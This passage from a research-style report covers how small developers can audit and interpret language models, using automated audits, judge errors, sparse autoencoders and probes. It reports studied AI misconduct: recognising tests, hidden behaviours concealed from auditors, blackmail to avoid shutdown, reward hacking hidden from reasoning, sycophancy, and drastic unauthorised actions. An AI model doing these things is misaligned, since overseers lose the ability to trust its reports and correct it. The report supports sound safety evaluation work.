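This may be less of a problem for small developers. In a separate experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, picked the standard audit as the real conversation 66% of the time. A small developer's model might mistake audits for real conversations just as easily, although the researchers tested no open-weight models. A team could also start its audits from recordings of real sessions, as *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does with public coding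 sessions.

It is less clear how much evaluation awareness distorts the results. Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 coding tasks with an impossible test and found no significant change in how often it cheated when the audits became more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that greater realism raised scores for concerning behaviour in three of the four models in the table and lowered them in the fourth, GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 complied with harmful requests more often when they were part of routine work than when the user announced them. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the standard audits had been drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic scenarios gave it little reason to do that. An unrealistic audit can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

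Realism can also make a test less effective. In Petri 2.0, some models did not detect the subtler opportunities to misbehave, so a good score could mean only that the target model missed them.

### Errors by judges and auditors

Judge models can miss serious failures, especially when they are small. Gautam and colleagues had Qwen models of different sizes score transcripts that GPT-5 had also scored. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, scored 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had rated severe as minor or as passes. The models with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so about 10% of the time, compared with 4% when GPT-5 scored the same transcripts again. These figures measure disagreement with GPT-5, which also makes mistakes.

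Comparisons with human labels are rarer and smaller. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's scores and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. They had refined the judge's instructions using these models' mistakes, so other judges might do worse. Ahlqvist and colleagues used 65 hand-labelled transcripts to check scores for evaluation awareness. A judge that scored one dimension at a time agreed with the human labels better than one that scored all dimensions at once, which is Petri's default. They did not check their scores for concerning behaviour against human labels.

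Changing the judge can change a model's score even if its answers stay the same (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*). Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* therefore recommends comparing differences between models under one fixed scoring scheme instead of using absolute scores. A team can also have a second judge score the saved transcripts. By the estimates above, scoring 170 transcripts this way would cost $9–29, and the team could start by reading the ones on which the judges disagree.

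Hosted judge models may refuse to score the most dangerous material. When Ahlqvist and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to rate how auditors had behaved in 893 transcripts, it declined 126, mostly about cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. Meridian Labs warns that providers may also block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. A small developer testing for these dangers may need an open-weight judge it can run itself.

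The auditor matters at least as much as the judge. Gautam and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in SimpleAudit scores each model explained, after allowing for the other two. The figures were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Strong auditors put more pressure on the target and lowered its scores. With GPT-5 as auditor, all the safety-trained targets scored so poorly that the differences between them almost disappeared. A strong auditor therefore helps to find faults but can make it harder to choose between models. A model that is strong on other tasks can also audit poorly. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 barely elicited an implanted quirk that the other auditors elicited easily.

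Scores also vary from run to run. A single SimpleAudit run on a safety-trained model typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, more than Borealis's lead over Gemma at 12 and 27 billion parameters.

An automated auditor cannot make up for gaps in its seeds, the instructions that tell it what to test. Seeds come from brainstorming, past incidents and earlier research, so they tend to cover familiar failures. Anthropic acknowledged that its first 111 seeds were too few to explore many unusual cases and has asked other researchers to contribute more. Small developers can add seeds for their own products fairly easily because seeds are written in ordinary language, so a nurse who can't program could write some for a medical AI assistant.

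Hidden behaviours are harder still to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that it does not disclose when asked. An AI investigator's success varied greatly with the training method. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and extra training against disclosure made behaviours harder to find. The investigator also had an advantage over a small developer, because every model it examined had a hidden behaviour.

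### Getting help from outside

Outside testers can find problems that a developer's own staff and tools miss, and customers have more reason to trust outsiders. Several kinds of organisation offer such testing, but small developers can't count on getting it from all of them.

Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, concentrate on the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still use only public information and products. When companies grant deeper access, they usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment. The terms are rarely public, so it is hard for a newcomer to judge what access, timing and publication rights are normal.

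Brundage and colleagues want much more thorough audits of leading companies, covering security and internal decisions as well as models. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. They also call for rapid growth in the number of auditors. Their proposal covers models no more than a year behind the state of the art, so most small developers would fall outside it. If demand from leading companies grows faster than the supply of auditors, small developers could find it even harder to hire one.

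Government institutes seem to have similar priorities. UK AISI used an early version of Petri to help test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. A small developer is more likely to use the institute's software than to work with its staff.

Any developer who can pay can hire commercial testers, but two people working for two weeks at an assumed $150 an hour would cost $24,000, far more than an automated audit. A small team could get more for its money by running the automated tools first, then hiring an expert for a few days to examine the worst results or attack the product in ways the tools don't cover.

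In a bug bounty, the developer pays outsiders for each valid fault they report. This limits spending on unproductive work, but someone has to sort through the reports, and a little-known product with small rewards may attract few skilled testers.

Anyone can test an open-weight model without a contract, which gives its developer an advantage. Ai2 has benefited from this, but a less well-known model may attract no testers.

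### From finding a fault to repairing it

A Petri audit produces scored transcripts, but the developer still has to work out what caused the behaviour and how to stop it. Sometimes the fix is simple. In Anthropic's whistleblowing experiments, GPT-5's score fell from about 0.25 to less than 0.05 when the system prompt no longer gave it freedom to act independently. A team that found this problem in its own product could edit the prompt or restrict the model's tools.

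Faults that come from training are harder to repair. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data may undo only part of the damage, as Qi and colleagues found. A model trained on the transcripts it failed might also learn to handle only those scenarios, so the team should keep some seeds out of training and use them for the retest.

Confirming a repair can take more tests than finding the fault did. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of Bloom transcripts and a repair halves the rate. With 100 transcripts before and 100 after, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 430 transcripts of each version, which would cost roughly $120–900 at the prices above. If the repair cut the rate from 10% to 1%, 100 transcripts of each version would usually be enough.

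## Open interpretability tools and what they cost

Interpretability tools can help a developer find the cause of a fault that an audit has revealed. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic traced the problem by reading the model's internal activity. The activity suggested that the model was wrongly treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples where the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

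Small developers can now download many interpretability tools. Using them is much cheaper than building them, but the tools often reveal less than simpler methods do.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. A single number rarely corresponds to a recognisable idea, because the model spreads each idea over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a much larger dictionary.

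1. **Record activations.** The researcher runs a large body of text through the model and saves the activation at one layer for every token.
2. **Train the SAE.** An encoder turns each activation into feature strengths, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation.
3. **Label the features.** A person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common.
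4. **Test the labels.** The researcher strengthens or suppresses a feature while the model is writing, and checks whether the text changes as the label predicts.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the equations that Google DeepMind used for the second step:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

- x is the activation and x̂ is the SAE's approximation of it. For Gemma 2 9B, x has 3,584 numbers.
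- f is the list of feature strengths. It is much longer than x, with about 16,000 to one million entries, but nearly all of them are zero.
- W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec are the parameters that training adjusts. Each column of W_dec is the direction in which one feature pushes the activation.
- σ sets a feature to zero unless its strength exceeds a threshold, which the SAE also learns.
- ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its approximation.
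- ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the price of each one.

Without the last term, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, which would be as hard to read as the original numbers. If λ is 0.001, the error is 0.200 and 60 features are active, the loss is 0.260. If ten more features reduced the error to 0.195, they would also add 0.010 to the last term and raise the loss to 0.265, so training would leave them out.

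In the fourth step, the researcher changes the activation h to h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the feature. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a case where a Qwen3 model began to mix Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the active features, found a strong one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English.

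### Tracing circuits

An SAE describes the features present at one layer, but not how the model computed them from earlier layers. Transcoders help show this by imitating the MLP, the part of each layer that transforms each token's activation separately. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features.

Attention, the other main part of a layer, moves information between tokens. If the researcher holds attention fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one becomes linear, so each feature's contribution is easy to calculate. Circuit tracing calculates these contributions for a whole prompt, draws them as an attribution graph, and then removes the features that hardly affect the answer. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might show a "Texas" feature leading to "Austin".

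A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the output of several layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, found that these transcoders produced simpler graphs than separate transcoders. However, their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and Google DeepMind released them only for Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, DeepMind also warns that circuit work can become very expensive on bigger models and suggests using smaller dictionaries.

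### Why a full suite needs an institution

The activations take up far more space than the text they come from. For one layer with 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, a billion tokens require:

1,000,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.2 terabytes

A model with 40 layers would need about 330 terabytes of storage. Google DeepMind used more text, stored each number in four bytes, and saved data from three places in each layer. The data from eight billion tokens at a single place in Gemma 2 9B took up about 110 terabytes, and the whole project saved about 22,500 terabytes. At an assumed cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing that much would cost $450,000 a month.

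Lieberum and colleagues also report using over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so 20% is about 6.3 × 10²². An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 44,000 hours, or $88,000 at $2 an hour. The true cost would be higher, because the team trained in 32-bit precision, which is slower. Even so, an outside team renting everything could easily pay more for storage than for compute.

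Most of this cost comes from the number of SAEs in the suite. For an SAE with 131,000 features, Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. But the release contains over 2,000 SAEs, covering every layer of two models, selected layers of a third, and several sizes and levels of sparsity. Many were smaller than this one, but training them all would still be far beyond a small team's means.

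The second suite, Gemma Scope 2, is more comprehensive, covering every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters, in both the pretrained and chat versions. McDougall and colleagues write that the engineering was harder than for the first suite, partly because of the multi-layer models. They saved some training time by starting those models from trained single-layer ones.

Alibaba's suite contains 544 sparse autoencoders and covers every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters. Interpretability companies can work with even larger models. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes applying core methods to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, in one overnight run.

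### What a small team can train

Almost anyone could afford to train a single SAE. Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* describes recording activations and training an SAE for one layer in about four hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Renting the card at an assumed 50 cents an hour would cost about $2. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, an independent release, covers all 64 layers of a larger model but uses only programming text. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained small SAEs on models with 3–4 billion parameters.

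The independent projects save most of their money by using less text. The storage figures below assume two bytes per number.

| Project | Tokens per SAE | Activation data for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Gemma 2 9B, typical SAE) | 8 billion | 57 terabytes |
| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | 110 million | 1.1 terabytes |
| Kroonen AI | 50 million | 0.4 terabytes |
| Sinha and colleagues (Llama 3.2 3B) | 200,000 | 1.2 gigabytes |

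Very small runs may not produce useful features. Sinha and colleagues report training on batches of 2,048 tokens, which gives about 98 training steps, fewer than the 100 they set aside for raising the learning rate to its full value. They also report a dictionary of 4,096 features but discuss features numbered 6910 and 15132, so at least one detail must be wrong.

Even a professional suite can be hard to use correctly. A few activations, often for the first token of a text, are far larger than the rest, and the Qwen team filtered them out before training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the team did not publish the exact threshold. In one test on Qwen3-8B with no filtering, the SAE's error on the ordinary content of the activations was about 178 times the variance it was supposed to explain, compared with 0.24 times for an SAE from Gemma Scope. A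 team that downloads the Qwen suite therefore has to choose its own filter and check the reconstruction before trusting the features.

Running a trained SAE takes little hardware. One with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million parameters, or 1.9 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model itself takes about 18 gigabytes, so both can fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card if the prompts are short. Lieberum and colleagues found that using two bytes per number instead of four made a negligible difference when running a trained SAE.

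### Shared tools

A small team also needs software to record activations, run SAEs and view the results. Researchers have built free tools for each of these tasks, and most of the tools work together.

| Tool | What it does | What the team saves |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Reads and changes activations in many open models | Writing separate code for each model |
| NNsight | Does the same, on the team's own machine or remotely | Rewriting an experiment to run it on a larger model |
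| National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) | Runs NNsight experiments on shared GPUs | Renting GPUs for large models |
| SAELens | Trains and loads SAEs | Writing and debugging training code |
| Neuronpedia | Displays, searches and steers labelled features online | Labelling features and hosting the data |
| circuit-tracer | Builds and prunes attribution graphs | Implementing circuit tracing |

NDIF could save the most on hardware because many users can share one running copy of a model (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least two H100s, which cost $96 a day at $2 an hour each. Northeastern University developed the service with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NDIF's *NNsight* page offers free access to several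 sizes of Llama 3.1 and to DeepSeek-R1 models. However, the service is intended for research and hosts a set list of models, so a company studying its own fine-tuned model will probably need its own GPUs.

Neuronpedia hosts over 50 million searchable features and vectors and more than five terabytes of data. Its collection includes both Gemma Scope suites, the Qwen suite, and independent SAEs for the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3. A small developer that starts from one of these models can look up a feature in a browser before installing anything. The platform has been open source since March 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*), so others could keep running it if its grants from Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and other funders ended.

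The tools are also starting to work with more models. A Neuronpedia update reports that circuit-tracer, which Anthropic released, can now use NNsight to work with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library after some setup. A team still needs transcoders for its model, and training them could cost far more than the tracing.

Researchers use this shared infrastructure. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests a new theory with TransformerLens and SAELens and uses SAEs from Gemma Scope in its experiments. Its other SAEs for Gemma needed only 50 million tokens each. There is much less evidence that small developers use the tools to make products safer.

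### Labelling features with AI

Google DeepMind labelled features automatically for Gemma Scope 2. A language model reads some passages that activate a feature and some that do not, then writes an explanation of the feature. The model then receives the explanation with a shuffled set of passages and identifies the ones that it expects to activate the feature. If the explanation is good, the model should classify most of them correctly.

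This makes labelling fairly cheap. If each feature takes 4,000 tokens of input and 200 of output, at the $3 and $15 per million assumed earlier for audits, one label costs 1.5 cents and a dictionary of 16,384 features costs about $250. The widest dictionary that DeepMind provides for every layer has 262,144 features and would cost about $3,900 per layer to label. A team investigating one fault could label only the few hundred features that are active in the bad answers, for less than $10.

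Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the tool behind the Russian example, remove the labelling step. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second model reconstructs the activation from the text alone. Researchers train the pair to reduce the reconstruction error, so the text has to contain information about the original activation.

NLAs are more expensive to run than SAEs. The main training stage of the NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about $1,150 at $2 an hour per GPU. Anthropic has released finished NLAs for several open models, so a small team may not have to pay this. But each explanation is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to explain every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. The explanations also contain false details. For example, an explanation of a passage about a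 historical dynasty might mention a king who isn't in the passage. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

### Using a suite on a fine-tuned model

Small developers mostly work with fine-tuned models, but published SAEs are usually trained on the original models. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the pretrained Gemma 2 9B work on its chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations with the SAE's approximations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The decline was almost as small as with SAEs trained on the chat model itself.

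The SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately than this result suggests. Lieberum and colleagues think fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, but also adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. These new features might be the ones a safety team cares about. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind further trained the pretrained models' SAEs on chat transcripts, which is cheaper than training new ones. A small developer could do the same with its own conversations.

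An off-the-shelf SAE trained only on general text may miss what a small developer's own data has taught its model. Anthropic researchers had taught a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 about a fictional study of errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit those errors and conceal this. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on general text and gave it to an AI agent that was auditing this model. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. In earlier work that they cite, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included documents about the fictional study and failed with one trained without them.

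NLAs did better in this experiment. Agents that used an NLA could identify the underlying cause even though the NLA's training text never mentioned the fictional study. But the researchers had started the NLA from a copy of the misaligned model, so it already contained the relevant knowledge. They report that NLAs generally transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully.

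### Finding hidden misbehaviour

The broadest comparison of interpretability with simpler methods comes from AuditBench, the collection of models with hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator one tool at a time in addition to ordinary conversation with the model. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

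| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts from another model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not need access to the model's activations. In text completion, the target model continues plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Prefilling makes the model begin its answer with chosen words. Both are free for anyone running an open-weight model. Without the varied prompts, these tools were no better than ordinary conversation.

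SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in some cases. With one kind of training, the investigator identified a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by default, 8 with SAEs, and 15 with prefilling and varied prompts. The SAEs came from Goodfire's release for the original Llama 3.3 70B, not the altered versions, so poor transfer may explain some of their weakness.

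On the hardest type of model to audit, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A clean result from any of these tools does not prove to a small developer that a model has no hidden behavior.

The investigator also made poor use of the evidence it received. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAEs identified features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues had already filtered the SAE results in several stages because the raw output was too long and noisy. Running such an agent is cheap, since each investigation stopped after the agent wrote 25,000 tokens, which would cost about 38 cents at $15 per million, plus the cost of the text it read. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger agent might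 interpret the features better.

Interpretability has a clearer advantage when a model's answers leave out relevant information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. They found signs in 4% of ordinary coding sessions (two sessions, both about designing tests) and took this as the background rate. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Such a check could help a small team decide whether to trust a good audit score. But the method is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model recognised the test a fifth of the time. It also missed some cases in which the model openly said it recognised the test.

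### Simpler ways to read and change a model

A linear probe is a much cheaper way to read activations. The developer collects examples with and without some property, such as honest and dishonest answers, and trains a simple classifier on the activations:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, σ is again the logistic function, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, training sets only 4,097 parameters, which an ordinary laptop can do in minutes once it has the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could also detect test awareness.

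Probes and prompts only find what the developer thought to look for. SAEs and NLAs can suggest an explanation that nobody had considered, such as the guess about the user's first language. This is probably their main advantage for a team that has seen odd behaviour and can't explain it.

AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford, found that even simple baselines steered models' behaviour better than SAEs did. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a Stanford web page about the dispute, cites a later paper that claims SAEs can outperform these baselines. Either way, a developer can often build a steering direction without an SAE, by subtracting the average activation on one set of examples from the average on another.

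An ordinary behavioural test can also be enough to reject a bad model. Sinha and colleagues applied six preference-training methods to three small models. ORPO cut Llama 3.2 3B's score on a conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12, while the other five methods left it between 6.23 and 6.62. Their SAE analysis found that ORPO had also weakened a feature they were tracking, which may help researchers understand the failure. But a developer could see from the test score alone that it should try another method.

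Google DeepMind has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, although it still hopes the new suite will be useful to others. A small team would probably do best to run behavioural tests first, then try prefilling and text completion, and use a probe if it has a specific suspicion. If the team still can't explain a serious fault, working with a free suite for a few days would cost little in compute but could easily cost $2,400 in staff time (three eight-hour days at $100 an hour).

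## Whether alignment practice can be written down

Most alignment tools come with instructions, but people who use them well also draw on experience that the instructions leave out. A free interpretability suite, for example, will help a team only if someone on it can tell a meaningful feature from a misleading one. If that experience matters a lot, a small developer could follow a published method exactly and still end up with a badly behaved model.

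### Lasers and nuclear weapons

Tacit knowledge is skill that people use but have not managed to write down in full. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face among thousands without being able to say how. His earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), used the example of cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall steers in the direction of the fall, and physics gives a formula for how sharp the turn must be at each speed. Almost no cyclist knows the formula, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

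The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in physics laboratories. *The TEA Set* (1974) describes his study of British groups that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Published articles described the design, but none of the groups got a laser working from written sources alone. The successful groups had all visited, phoned or exchanged staff with people who had already built one. Advice from someone who had never built a working laser was not enough, and some groups failed even with good contacts.

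Collins later followed a physicist, Bob Harrison, who was building one of these lasers, and saw how written instructions can leave out a necessary detail. Certain electrical leads had to be short. Someone who followed the circuit diagram correctly but laid out the parts in the most convenient way would make them too long, and the laser would fail. The earliest builders apparently used short leads without knowing that the length mattered, so they could not have mentioned it in their articles. Once somebody had worked this out, one sentence was enough to pass it on, whereas no amount of text is enough to teach someone to ride a bicycle.

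In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked how far weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who said they could not be sure from computer simulations whether a new design would work. Designers had to judge which results to trust, a skill that took years to learn. Most countries that built a bomb later took longer than the original wartime project, even when they had good information about it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers retired without training successors, the world could partly lose the ability to make these weapons. But they noted that later programmes needed less skill in some areas because they could buy equipment that the first designers had to invent.

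If the claim holds for alignment, developers can publish a method in full and other teams will still fail with it. Alignment has one big advantage over laser-building, because anyone can copy a program exactly. But the copy then runs on a different model, with different data and for a different purpose.

### The missing details of RLHF

In 2020, OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise posts from the website Reddit. It published a paper, the human preference data and one of the trained models. Huang and colleagues later repeated the work on Pythia, an open family of models, and described how in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used. They list more than 20 details that matter, including these:

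- Programs train on several texts at once and pad the shorter ones with a filler token. Many programmers use the end-of-text token for this and tell the program to ignore filler. The model then never learns to end its answers.
- Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to stay off. PPO compares the probability of an answer before and after each update, and with dropout that probability changes even when the model has not.
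- The reward model learned from complete summaries, so its score for a summary that breaks off in the middle means little. Such summaries need a fixed low score instead.

In related work from 2023, Huang and other colleagues found that even the choice of software framework mattered. TensorFlow and PyTorch both offer a standard method for updating parameters, but they put a tiny constant in different places in the formula. With PyTorch's version, the model changed more in the first few steps.

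With any of these mistakes, training would still finish but produce a somewhat worse model. A newcomer might blame the method or the data, while an experienced engineer would at least suspect a bug.

The reproduction did succeed, though, and its larger models beat the one OpenAI had released. Like the length of the leads, the details were easy to write down once someone had found them. Hugging Face has since built PPO training with many of these details into its TRL library, so users can get them right without knowing about them. Many small teams avoid PPO altogether and use DPO, which has fewer parts that can go wrong. The claim was therefore fairly accurate for RLHF in 2020 and is much less accurate now, but outsiders took about four years to catch up.

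### What OpenAI's testers noticed

It is harder to write down how to recognise a bad model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing it three days later. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used this feedback.

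According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the GPT-4o update had generally done well in tests on fixed sets of prompts and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company had no release test for it and had not told its testers to look for it.

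Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust test results over its testers' impressions. OpenAI later said it would block releases because of such impressions even when the numbers looked good. This may be hard to do consistently. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert writes that strange models are common during development and that identifying what is wrong with one can be very difficult. By his count, OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and he admits that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky.

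The episode is also only one case, and it is known because the testers were right. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If they felt that way about all its other releases, a company that always acted on such doubts would release very little.

Sycophancy is much easier to catch now that developers know to look for it. Petri includes it among its standard scores, so a small developer can download the tool and test for sycophancy at little cost. But the tool can't replace testers who have talked to dozens of models and might notice the next fault before anyone has written a test for it.

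### How good scores can mislead

Even a test aimed at the right fault can be misleading. In 2025, Anthropic showed that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

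The researchers got better results by training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to act and why. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, reports that 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like situations. A small developer that trained on test-like situations could therefore pay for 28 times as much data and get a model that was safe mainly in situations resembling the test.

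Anthropic could not have seen the difference from the test score alone. It also needed audits quite unlike the training data. The advice to test on unfamiliar situations is easy to write down, but deciding which situations are different enough takes some understanding of what the model might have learned.

Google had a similar experience with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developer did not intend. Its announcement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), accompanies the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026). In one small training run, which did not feed into any production model, Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning as well as in its solutions.

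*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Over the course of training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 would go unmentioned. If the total then rose by 26%, it would take 126 at the end, with about 46 unmentioned. A developer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

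In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty had made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. Google now cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Any small developer can follow that rule at no cost, but a team that had never heard of it could easily make the same mistake, because punishing a model for planning to cheat sounds sensible.

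### What guides, logs and courses have captured

Developers have written down far more of this experience than they had a few years ago. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains in more than 200 pages how the company built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. It is particularly useful because it includes the failures. After about a trillion tokens of pretraining, the team noticed that the new model was performing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The cause was a bug in the random numbers that set the starting parameters on different GPUs, and the team had to restart training.

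A newcomer with no earlier model to compare against might have missed this. Published results can partly substitute for an earlier model. Ai2 releases versions of its models from many points in training, so a team can compare its own model's progress with theirs.

The playbook also advises developers to talk to their models. When the SmolLM3 team talked to SmolLM3, it ignored instructions to play a character, because a bug had removed such instructions from the training data. Fixing the bug barely changed the benchmark scores, so the team would probably not have found it through benchmarks alone. A guide can tell a small developer to have these conversations and suggest what to ask, but someone still has to notice when an answer is wrong.

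Training logs record decisions before anyone knows how they will turn out. Meta published the logbook for OPT-175B, a large language model, in 2022. The staff restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months, often after hardware failures, and lowered the learning rate when training became unstable. A reader can see what the engineers tried first and how long they waited before giving up on it. Comparable records of safety decisions seem to be much rarer. Companies publish long safety reports on finished models but seldom show how staff chose between candidates or which worries they decided to ignore.

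Courses let people practise what they read. Hugging Face offers a free one on fine-tuning and preference training. ARENA, a training programme for alignment engineers, publishes its exercises on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluation. Anyone can work through these alone, but people still compete for places on ARENA's in-person programme and on MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. This suggests they expect to learn something from personal contact, although they may also be hoping for a job.

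The best evidence would be a study like Collins's that counted how many teams succeed when working from documents alone. No such study seems to exist for alignment, and individual attempts have had mixed results. Zhang's small reproduction of Constitutional AI made the model safer but taught it to repeat itself. Maiya and colleagues built a working version of character training without full details of how the leading companies do it. They were skilled researchers, so their success doesn't show that beginners could have done it.

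### Whether AI agents can supply the judgement

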